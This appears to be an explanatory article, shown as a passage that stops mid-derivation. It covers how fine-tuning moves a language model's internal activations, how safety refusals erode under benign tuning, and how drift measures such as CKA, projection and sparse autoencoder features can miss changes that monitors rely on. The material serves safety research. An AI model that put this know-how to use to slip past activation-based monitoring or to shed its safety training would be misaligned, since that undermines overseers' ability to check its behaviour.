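# Representation drift in safety fine-tuning: how training objectives limit the movement of a model's internal activations

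## Fine-tuning, activations and the starting model

Representation drift is the change in a language model's internal activations caused by further training. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Along the way it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and compare. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text (pretraining) and then on smaller, chosen sets of examples (fine-tuning), some of which teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning on an unrelated subject, such as school mathematics, can weaken those refusals. Researchers therefore want to know how far the activations move during fine-tuning, and whether the choice of training objective (the quantity that training minimises) can limit that movement.

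### One prompt through a model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a user types "Tell me how to forge a prescription" into a chat model, the model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to that vector and calls the running total the residual stream. The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

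A transformer, the standard design for language models, has many layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their result back to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, who leave out the normalisation steps, layer ℓ computes

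h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. The vector at layer 20 is thus the original token vector plus everything that twenty layers have added to it.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final token into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For simplicity, suppose "Sorry" has probability 0.9, "Sure" has 0.1, and all other tokens have a negligible chance. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. A reply that opens with "Sorry" will usually go on to refuse.

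Now a company fine-tunes this model on worked maths solutions and enters the same prompt. The first layer's weights have changed slightly, so it adds a different vector to the stream. The second layer receives this altered input, and its own weights have changed too. The differences may build up over the layers or partly cancel. Suppose the final probabilities are 0.6 for "Sorry" and 0.4 for "Sure".

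To measure representation drift, a researcher runs identical text through the starting model and the fine-tuned model, records the residual stream at the same layer and token position in each, and compares the two vectors. If each model writes its own reply instead, the vectors will differ partly because the words differ, and the comparison will not isolate the effect of the training.

### How developers fine-tune

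Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example responses, token by token. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) widens the gap between their log-probabilities relative to a reference model, which is a frozen copy, usually of the starting model. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. When a program can check the answer, as in maths and coding, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and researchers most often use an algorithm called GRPO for it.

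Each of these objectives can be used with full-parameter training, which updates every weight, or with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a low-rank addition to each one it adapts. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 addition to it has 131,072 trainable parameters. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained all parameters in their SFT runs. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, used LoRA for each of the six objectives they compared. The two groups' SFT results can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the loss. LoRA does not directly limit how far activations move, because a low-rank addition can still be large in magnitude.

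Some objectives include a term that holds the model's probabilities close to those of the reference model, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens z it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) · log [P(z) / Q(z)].

Take P as the maths-tuned model (0.6, 0.4) and Q as the model before tuning (0.9, 0.1). With natural logarithms,

D(P‖Q) = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.31.

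Swapping the two distributions gives 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23, so the direction of the comparison has to be stated. The formula uses only the probabilities, so two models that assign the same probabilities on a prompt have zero divergence there, however different their activations are. A low value on maths prompts also doesn't guarantee a low value on a request for forged prescriptions.

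### Three kinds of change under one name

Researchers use "drift" for changes in weights, in activations and in outputs. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines weight change for a layer as the square root of the summed squared differences between the attention matrices before and after SFT. Representation drift is change in the activations on fixed inputs. Output drift is change in next-token probabilities or, in many papers, in the scores given to whole responses. Vennemeyer and colleagues, for example, measured "persona drift" by giving their models a questionnaire on Dark Triad traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) and scoring the answers.

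A toy model shows how much these quantities can differ. Its residual stream has two numbers, and on our prompt the embedding sets them to h = (2.2, 0). The unembedding multiplies h by u = (1, 0) entry by entry and sums the results to get the score of "Sorry" over "Sure". The score is 2.2, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.90 for "Sorry". The table lists several edits to the weights, with all movements given as straight-line distances.

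| Edit | Weights move | Activation moves | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn h and u together by 90 degrees | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.90 |
| Write 3 into the second number of h, which u ignores | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| Lower the first number of h to 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| Shrink u to (0.18, 0) and leave h alone | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Change the vector of a word absent from the prompt | 5.0 | 0 | 0.90 |

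The smallest weight change in the table produces as much output drift as any other edit, but it does not move the recorded activation. The largest weight change has no effect on this prompt, though it might affect another.

The 90-degree turn illustrates a property of real transformers. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream's axes have no meaning of their own, so researchers say it lacks a privileged basis. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such an exact rotation, but a raw distance between activations will count any movement of this kind as drift. A measure based only on distances between pairs of activations can make the opposite error. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) rotated activations and left the later layers as they were. Such a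 measure would have detected no change, because every pairwise distance stayed the same, even though the rotation could change what the later layers computed.

Examples from trained models are less tidy. Elcock and colleagues followed SFT runs through intermediate checkpoints and found that some behaviours, including sycophancy, got worse early and then partly recovered. The activations kept moving further from their starting point throughout, even as the behaviours recovered.

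*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a similar case in which experimenters wrote a behavioural change into a model's weights along a chosen direction and then fine-tuned the model. The behaviour could revert substantially, even though on average only 0.4% of the weight edit was reversed, and no run exceeded 2%. The fine-tuning update along the edited direction was 2.9 times as large as along random directions, but about 93% of it pointed away from the axis that would have undone the edit.

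*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives some mathematical support for inferring small internal change from small weight change. It derives an equivalence between a weight update and a shift added to the activations, but the equivalence is local and first-order, so it may fail when the update is large. *Fora* (2026) also objects that the directions in which a weight matrix is large need not be those that a given capability uses.

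*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compares pretrained and domain-tuned models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families and reports consistently high cosine similarity between their weights. This is weak evidence that behaviour is unchanged, because an update one-hundredth as long as the weight vector and at right angles to it leaves a cosine similarity of 0.99995, however much it changes the model's answers. The paper also compares which neurons activate in each layer, which measures representation drift more directly, and again finds small changes.

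### Safety training, later tuning and "pretrained" models

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave well. Meta trained Llama-2-7b-Chat this way, first with instruction tuning (SFT on examples of instructions and good responses) and then with repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback on safety data. This training is meant to cause some drift, because a model whose activations and outputs did not change would have learned nothing.

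Much of the research on drift and safety concerns a later stage, in which someone takes a model that already refuses harmful requests and tunes it for another task. Elcock and colleagues, for example, trained four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on maths and coding problems. In this setting, changes in how the model treats harmful requests are a side effect, usually an unwelcome one. A loss that limits drift therefore helps to preserve the earlier safety training, but it could interfere with safety training if applied during that stage.

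Papers often call a model "pretrained" even when it has already had safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) describes fine-tuning as involving "deviation from the original pre-trained models", although the models in the study, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were already safety-trained. This usage makes sense to someone who downloads a chat model and thinks of all its earlier training as pretraining. But it means that a paper's "distance from the pretrained model" is often the distance from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, and the experiment may not include the true pretrained base, which had no safety training. "Starting model" is a safer term for the checkpoint from which a run begins and from which drift is measured.

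Suppose the pretrained base gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.2 on our prompt, the chat model 0.9 and the maths-tuned model 0.6. The maths tuning caused output drift relative to the chat model, but it brought the output closer to the base. A KL penalty with the chat model as reference would pull the probability back up towards 0.9, whereas one with the base as reference would pull it further down. Activations have many more dimensions than this single probability, so they can also move away from both checkpoints at once.

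### Origins of the question

The question has two older sources, both concerning models that are now outdated. One is a group of studies of BERT, a Google transformer trained to fill in hidden words in a text. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) started from the pretrained 12-layer version and tuned it separately on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), finding answers in a passage (SQuAD) and parsing grammar. Using samples of 5,000 tokens, they checked whether pairs of tokens with similar activations in the pretrained model still had similar activations in the tuned model.

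Most of the change was in the top layers. After MNLI training, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity to the base model of 0.84 out of 1. The SQuAD model stayed close to the base through layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while the parsing model diverged as early as layers 4 and 5. Merchant and colleagues acknowledged that this pattern might partly result from how training works, because the error signal weakens as it passes down to the lower layers. They therefore also froze the lower layers during training, and MNLI accuracy did not drop much until they froze the last two layers as well.

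Activations on Wikipedia sentences stayed much closer to the base model's than activations on text from the tuning task did, so measured drift depends on the test text as well as the model. Small classifiers that predict grammatical information from the activations were nearly as accurate after tuning as before. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) likewise found that tuning adjusted the representations to the task while largely preserving their spatial arrangement. These studies used small models with simple labelled tasks and no refusal behaviour to lose, so they cannot establish how fine-tuning changes a modern chat model.

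The main evidence on safety comes from Qi and colleagues. They tuned each of their two chat models for a single pass over either Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, and then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that received a 5. After Alpaca, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. After Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. But someone tuning a model on Alpaca or Dolly would have no reason to expect any damage.

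Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made Llama-2 lose more of its safety. Qi and colleagues suggested that larger and less stable updates might push the model further from its safety training. They also considered that the model might be forgetting that training, or that being helpful might conflict with being harmless. They could not tell which explanation was right, because they graded responses and did not record activations. They could not have recorded activations for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune the model without giving them access to its weights.

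## How movement of activations is measured

A model's activations on a set of prompts form a table with one row per prompt and one column per dimension. Most studies compare the tables from before and after fine-tuning using a single number per layer. The usual measures can give completely different results for the same pair of models.

A small example illustrates the disagreements. In the starting model, harmful prompts 1 and 3 have two-dimensional activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and harmless prompts 2 and 4 have (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The table shows four effects that fine-tuning could have on these activations.

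| Effect on the activations | Mean distance | Mean shift | Mean cosine | CKA | Separation ratio | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double them all | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Rotate them all by 90 degrees anticlockwise | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Add (3, 0) to them all | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| Stretch the first coordinate by two | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 0 |

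In the formulas that follow, a_i is the starting model's activation on prompt i, b_i is the fine-tuned model's activation on the same prompt, and n is the number of prompts.

### Distances and angles

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between a_i and b_i, which researchers usually average over the prompts. Mean shift averages the movements themselves and then takes the length of the result:

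mean distance = (1/n) Σ ‖b_i − a_i‖

mean shift = ‖(1/n) Σ (b_i − a_i)‖

Mean distance includes all movement, even movement that no later layer uses. Movements in opposite directions cancel in the mean shift, so the mean shift for the 90-degree rotation is zero although every prompt's activation has moved by 1.41. The mean shift can never exceed the mean distance. The two are equal when all the activations move in the same direction, as they do after adding (3, 0). Activations in the residual stream usually get longer with depth, so both measures should be divided by the typical length of the starting activations when comparing layers.

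Cosine similarity uses the angle between a_i and b_i and ignores their lengths. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, defines drift as one minus its average:

drift = 1 − (1/n) Σ (a_i · b_i) / (‖a_i‖ ‖b_i‖)

Doubling the activations therefore produces no measured drift. The measure also depends on where each prompt starts. Adding (3, 0) moves all four prompts identically, but the cosine between old and new positions is 1 for prompt 1, −1 for prompt 2, and about 0.32 for the other two.

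Nabi applied this measure to a Qwen3-0.6B base model and a public checkpoint trained with GRPO, using 400 prompts. Drift reached 0.511 at the final layer. Nabi did not train the GRPO checkpoint, so some of the difference might come from steps other than GRPO.

### Centered kernel alignment

The measures above compare activations before and after fine-tuning for each prompt separately. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead measures how closely the prompts' activations keep the same arrangement relative to one another. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for comparing neural networks.

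The calculation first centres each model's activations by subtracting their average over the prompts. It then takes the dot product of every pair of prompts, which gives one n-by-n table (a Gram matrix) for each model. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, with each table read as one long vector. If A and B hold the centred activations, one row per prompt, the linear version works out as

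CKA = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For the stretched activations, AᵀA has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, BᵀB has 8 and 2, and BᵀA has 4 and 2. All other entries are zero, so CKA = (16 + 4) / (√8 · √68) = 20/23.3 ≈ 0.86.

The other three changes leave CKA at exactly 1. Rotation does not alter any dot product. Doubling the activations multiplies every dot product by four, but the denominator cancels this factor. Centring removes the shift of (3, 0).

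Kornblith and colleagues wanted these invariances because they were comparing networks trained from different random starting weights. The fifth neuron of one network has no particular relation to the fifth neuron of another, so a measure that depended on the axes would be useless. They rejected the broader invariance of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. They proved that any measure with this property gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are examples.

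"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested similarity measures on ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different starting weights. As a sanity check, a measure should rate each layer of one network as most similar to the corresponding layer of another. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the CCA variants between 1.4% and 15.1%. On transformers the gap largely disappeared, and one CCA variant did slightly better than linear CKA.

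A fine-tuned model, by contrast, inherits its axes from the starting model, so CKA's invariance to rotation is less necessary, and its invariance to shifts becomes a serious drawback. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model more sycophantic by adding roughly the same vector to its activations on every prompt, as some changes of persona may do. CKA will be about 1 however long that vector is. The length of the mean shift measures how far the activations moved, and projecting the shift onto a sycophancy direction measures how much of that movement is towards sycophancy.

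### Concept separation and projection

A concept direction is the difference between the average activation on prompts that show a concept and the average on prompts that do not. In the example, the harmful prompts average (0.5, 0.5) and the harmless ones (−0.5, −0.5), so the direction is (1, 1). Elcock and colleagues compared the length of this difference after and before training:

separation ratio = ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ after / ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ before

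Here μ_pos and μ_neg are the two averages. A ratio below 1 means that they have moved closer together, but not necessarily that the groups have become harder to tell apart. If all activations shrink by half, the ratio is 0.5, but the spread within each group also halves, so a classifier could separate the groups as well as before. The ratio is also unaffected by any shift that both groups share and any rotation of the direction.

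Projection measures movement along a direction chosen in advance. With u as a vector of length 1 in that direction,

projection = (1/n) Σ (b_i − a_i) · u

Adding (3, 0) produces a projection of 2.12 on the harmful direction, which could have a large practical effect. In the starting model, a classifier that labels a prompt harmful whenever its activation has a positive dot product with (1, 1) would always be right. After the shift, all four prompts have positive dot products, so the same classifier would label them all harmful. The separation ratio is still 1, because a classifier with a higher threshold could separate the groups perfectly.

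Projection onto u misses all movement at right angles to u. If the researcher had chosen (0, 1) as the direction, the projection of the same shift would have been zero. Some projection is also likely by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a shift in a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given u, so a reported projection needs to be compared with projections onto random directions. If a researcher subtracts each model's average activation before projecting, any shift common to all inputs disappears, as it does in CKA.

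A direction taken from the starting model may no longer separate the same groups well after training. In the rotated example, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts becomes (−1, 1), at right angles to the original. The old classifier now misclassifies two of the four prompts, though a new one could classify them all correctly. Nabi found a less extreme case, in which the direction separating maths problems from questions of factual recall had an average cosine of 0.453 with its counterpart in the GRPO checkpoint, an angle of about 63 degrees. A new classifier trained on the checkpoint's activations still separated the groups perfectly. The old direction retained some information, since two random directions in this model's 1,024 dimensions would have a cosine of around 0.03 in size. But anyone monitoring the trained model along the old direction alone would have missed much of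 the distinction.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A researcher who does not know which direction to look at can use a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites each activation h as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

f(h) = ReLU(W·h + c), ĥ = V·f(h) + e

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, c and e so that ĥ is close to h while most entries of f(h) are zero. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts on which it is largest. To measure drift, they pass both models' activations through the same autoencoder and calculate the change in each feature j:

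Δ_j = (1/n) Σ [f_j(b_i) − f_j(a_i)]

An autoencoder for the example could have four features, pointing right, left, up and down. In the starting model, each feature has an average activation of 0.25, because one prompt in four activates it. Adding (3, 0) raises the average for "right" to 3, lowers the average for "left" to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged. These averages are more informative than a single distance, provided the labels are correct. The 90-degree rotation leaves all four averages at 0.25, although every prompt now activates a different feature, so comparing the features prompt by prompt is also useful.

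An autoencoder trained on the starting model may have no feature for a direction that only the fine-tuned model uses. Any movement in that direction ends up in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. If the error is much larger for the fine-tuned model, a list of changed features is probably incomplete.

### Choices that alter the result

Measured drift depends a good deal on the choice of layer. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) pretrained small transformers (up to 57 million parameters, excluding embeddings) on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about who did what to whom. CKA with the pretrained model fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed stable. An average over all layers would have hidden this contrast. For each model and concept, Elcock and colleagues chose the layer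 where held-out examples of the concept were easiest to separate. This gives a clear direction to follow, but drift at the chosen layer may not be typical of the model.

The researcher also has to choose which token's activations to compare within a layer. Nabi used the last token of the input, from which the model computes the first token of its reply, and so did Elcock and colleagues. Measuring at that token might miss a change that develops over a long answer. To look for such a change, the researcher can give both models the same written reply and record activations at tokens throughout it.

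Averaging activations over tokens, known as pooling, can hide a large movement at a single token. If one token's activation in a 20-token prompt moves by 10 and the others stay still, the pooled activation moves by only 0.5. Movements in opposite directions also cancel, as they do in the mean shift.

The test prompts can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. Nabi first compared maths problems from one dataset with trivia questions from another. A classifier using only prompt length could separate them with an AUROC of 0.994, where AUROC is the probability that a random prompt from one group scores higher than a random prompt from the other. Nabi then used four datasets and matched the prompt lengths, which reduced this figure to 0.66. But a classifier based on word frequencies still had an AUROC of 0.991, so the "reasoning" direction may partly represent mathematical vocabulary.

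Measurements of similarity also need enough prompts to be stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models stabilised with about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasised close neighbours needed 30,000. The number needed for language models may be different.

Many transformers have a few residual-stream coordinates that are far larger than the rest. Suppose every activation in the example also has a third coordinate of 100, which fine-tuning does not change. The 90-degree rotation of the other two coordinates then gives a cosine of 0.9999 instead of 0, so the activations appear almost unchanged. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance is one remedy, but it also magnifies coordinates that are mostly noise. Reporting results with and without the largest coordinates shows how much the measurement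 depends on them.

### How reliable is CKA?

Centring removes the effect of a large constant coordinate on CKA, but not the effect of a large coordinate that varies. Suppose the third coordinate is 10 on prompts 1 and 2 and −10 on prompts 3 and 4, and fine-tuning sets the other two coordinates to zero. Prompt 1, a harmful request, then has the same activation as prompt 2, a harmless one, and prompt 3 has the same activation as prompt 4. The separation ratio is 0, but CKA is 0.99998.

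Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found a comparable failure in BERT. They deleted principal components (the independent directions of variation in the activations) from its last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between networks trained from different random seeds. CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on the activations had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an image network, ResNet-18, and found that CKA did not detect the change until 99% of the components were gone.

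This happens because CKA weights the match between two components in proportion to the product of their variances, as Kornblith and colleagues showed. *Normalized Space Alignment* and Ding and colleagues deleted the small components first. Deleting the largest has the opposite effect. In synthetic data with a few dominant components, *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed only the top one, and CKA dropped from 1 to 0.27. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces the extra weight on large components to the squaring in CKA's formula.

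Kornblith and colleagues intended this weighting, because separately trained networks tend to share the large components. Ding's threshold is also stricter than a fine-tuning study needs, because two networks pretrained from different seeds usually differ much more than a model and its fine-tuned copy. Variation between reruns of the same fine-tuning would be a more suitable baseline. Even so, a high CKA is poor evidence that fine-tuning has preserved refusal, since the activations that matter for refusal may account for little of the total variance.

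CKA can also be low when little of importance has changed. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) derives the value CKA approaches when some of the points move far from the others. If prompt 1 in the original example moves ten units to the right, CKA falls to 0.54, and moving it further lowers CKA towards 0.47. With thousands of prompts, a single distant outlier can push CKA close to zero. In one experiment, Davari and colleagues moved part of an image network's last-layer activations in a direction that did not affect a linear classifier. CKA quickly dropped to zero, although the classifier was still more than 90% accurate.

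Davari and colleagues then trained a network to produce CKA values of their choosing. They made its "CKA maps", which show the similarity between every pair of layers, resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. Accuracy, originally 85.9%, stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. This shows that deliberate training can change CKA substantially with little change in behaviour. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary fine-tuning, and Davari and colleagues acknowledged that many applications may not involve the transformations they studied. However, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding enough irrelevant random noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers their CKA.

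A separate problem arises when there are few prompts and many dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared tables of random numbers and found that standard CKA approached 1 as the number of columns grew. They cite an approximation that, for two random tables with N rows and P columns each, simplifies to

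CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated tables would have a CKA of about 0.98 on 100 prompts and 0.29 on 10,000. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so the inflation is probably smaller, but a CKA of 0.98 from 100 prompts is still weak evidence of similarity.

A debiased version of CKA is a good solution to this problem. Kornblith and colleagues added it to a later edition of their paper, and in tests by Murphy and colleagues it correctly gave values near zero for random data. Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the rows of one table as a control, so that prompt 1 in one model is matched with, say, prompt 57 in the other. If CKA barely falls after the shuffle, it was not measuring how the models represent particular prompts.

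Even a reliable CKA value is hard to interpret near 1. Stretching the first coordinate by 10% in the four-prompt example lowers CKA only to 0.9955. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that if the centred Gram matrix changes by a fraction ε of its size, CKA falls by at most 2ε², so a 10% change lowers it by at most 0.02. One remedy is to convert CKA to an angle with the arccosine function, which turns 0.9955 into 5.4 degrees and the earlier 0.86 into 31 degrees. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) lists this among several variants of CKA and shows that they give different results on the same data. A CKA of 0.95 is therefore hard to compare between papers that don't state which variant they used.

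Other measures can serve as a check. The Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

Procrustes distance = min over R of ‖B − A·R‖²

where R can be any rotation or reflection. In Ding's test on BERT it detected the damage after the deletion of about 85% of the components, when the classifier was still 70% accurate. Davari and colleagues recommend it as one of several measures to use alongside CKA. With the usual centring and rescaling, however, it also ignores a shift common to all prompts, so it would miss the same changes of persona.

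Measures based on nearest neighbours depend only on whether the same prompts remain close together. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can agree on the order of all distances between prompts and still have a low CKA, because CKA also depends on the sizes of those distances. *RL's Razor* (2025) defines a compromise called CKNNA, which applies the CKA formula only to pairs of prompts that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models. CKNNA is less affected by distant outliers than CKA, but it also does not detect a shift common to all prompts.

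The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Euclidean distance | Any movement of any prompt | Whether the movement is shared, and whether later layers use it |
| Mean shift | Movement common to all prompts | Rotation, stretching and other movements that cancel on average |
| Per-prompt cosine | Changes in the direction of each activation | Changes in length; most other changes if a few coordinates are very large |
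| Linear CKA | Changes in how the prompts are arranged, mainly along high-variance directions | Common shifts, rotations and uniform scaling; often the loss of low-variance directions |
| Procrustes distance, centred and rescaled | Changes in arrangement, with less emphasis on high-variance directions | Common shifts, rotations and uniform scaling |
| Separation ratio | Two groups of prompts moving closer together or further apart on average | Common shifts, rotation of the concept direction, changes in spread within a group |
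| Projection on a chosen direction | Average movement towards or away from one concept | Movement at right angles to the direction; rotation of the concept away from it |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Which labelled features become stronger or weaker | Directions for which the autoencoder has no feature; if averaged, swaps of features between prompts |

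## What each training loss does to keep a model near its start

The usual fine-tuning losses depend only on the probabilities that a model assigns to text and include none of the distances in the previous table, so any effect they have on activations is indirect. They differ in whether they pull the model back towards its start, and on which inputs.

In the formulas below, x is a prompt, y is a response, y_t is its t-th token, and y_<t is the text before that token. The model in training is π, the frozen reference model is π_ref, and E is an average. Logarithms are natural.

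### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT minimises the negative log-probability of each example response:

L_SFT = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

At each position, the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the token scores is the model's probabilities minus a vector that has 1 for the example's token and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the example has "Sure" where the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.1 and "Sorry" 0.9. The update raises the score of "Sure" with strength 0.9 and lowers the score of "Sorry" with the same strength. Once the probability of "Sure" reaches 0.99, the strength is only 0.01. SFT therefore slows down as the model fits the examples, but the loss does not depend on where the model started.

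How far SFT moves the outputs depends on where the examples come from. If they are unfiltered samples from the starting model, the average gradient at the start is zero, because each token appears in them as often as the model predicts it. If they come from another source, SFT pulls the model towards that source's distribution, which *RL's Razor* notes can be arbitrarily far away. For its maths runs, that paper tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on solutions generated by DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model.

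SFT can also raise the probability of text outside the training set. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on the preferred responses in a dataset of preference pairs. The SFT loss has no term that penalizes the rejected responses, and their log-probabilities rose too, although the model never trained on them.

Two variants of SFT change only the prompt, and neither pulls the model towards a reference. Conditional fine-tuning puts a control marker c, such as a label for "safe" or "unsafe", before the prompt x and minimises −Σ log π(y_t | c, x, y_<t). The user supplies the marker when running the model. Inoculation prompting replaces x with x′, which adds an instruction to show some undesirable behaviour. This is meant to teach the model to show the behaviour only when a prompt asks for it. Vennemeyer and colleagues altered each training prompt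 in this way with probability 0.5.

### SFT with a KL penalty

Elcock and colleagues add output drift to the SFT loss:

L = L_SFT + β · E[D(π ‖ π_ref)]

Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position takes so much memory that the number of examples per GPU had to be cut from four to one.

When π starts as a copy of π_ref, the divergence between them is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and the first update is the same as in plain SFT. The divergence term pulls π back toward π_ref only after π has moved.

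A small β does little to change the probabilities that training moves toward. At a position where the examples always have the same next token, the reference gives that token some probability q. If the model becomes certain of the token, its SFT loss falls by log(1/q) and the divergence rises from zero to the same amount, so the penalty cancels only a fraction β of the gain. With q = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the total loss is lowest when the token has a probability of about 0.90. With β = 0.05, the best probability is within a few billionths of 1, though real training stops well before that point. Elcock and colleagues tried β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5.

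Vennemeyer and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, which would cancel a thousandth of the gain in this example. A large effect from such a small weight would need another explanation, such as a difference in how the code scales the two terms. Their printed formula also has a minus sign before the divergence, which would reward drift because training minimises the loss. This is probably a misprint, since they describe the term as a penalty.

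The order of the two distributions affects what the penalty discourages. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that forward KL, D(π_ref ‖ π), penalises the model for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the reference, while reverse KL, D(π ‖ π_ref), penalises it for giving high probability to outputs that are unlikely under the reference. Suppose the reference gives "Sorry" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and tuning cuts "Sorry" to 0.0001. Forward KL is then 8.0 and would keep growing if "Sorry" fell further. Reverse KL would stay at about 2.3, because the reference gave "Sure" a probability as high as 0.1. Elcock and colleagues used reverse KL, so the penalty for abandoning a refusal completely would have been limited even on a prompt that it covered.

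In their runs, however, the penalty covered only the maths and coding examples. It was computed after each prefix of a written solution and did not include requests such as one for a forged prescription. A developer could extend the penalty to such requests by adding them to the penalised text. They wouldn't need to write new answers, because the reference model supplies the target probabilities.

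### Deriving DPO from a KL-limited reward

SFT and its KL penalty work on individual tokens. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training compares whole responses and gives the model examples of what to avoid.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the standard objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward function r(x, y) scores responses, and training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty:

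E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the whole response, the product of its token probabilities. To find the best π, write the divergence as an average of log(π/π_ref) and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For a given prompt, the objective then equals

β · log Z(x) − β · D(π ‖ π*)

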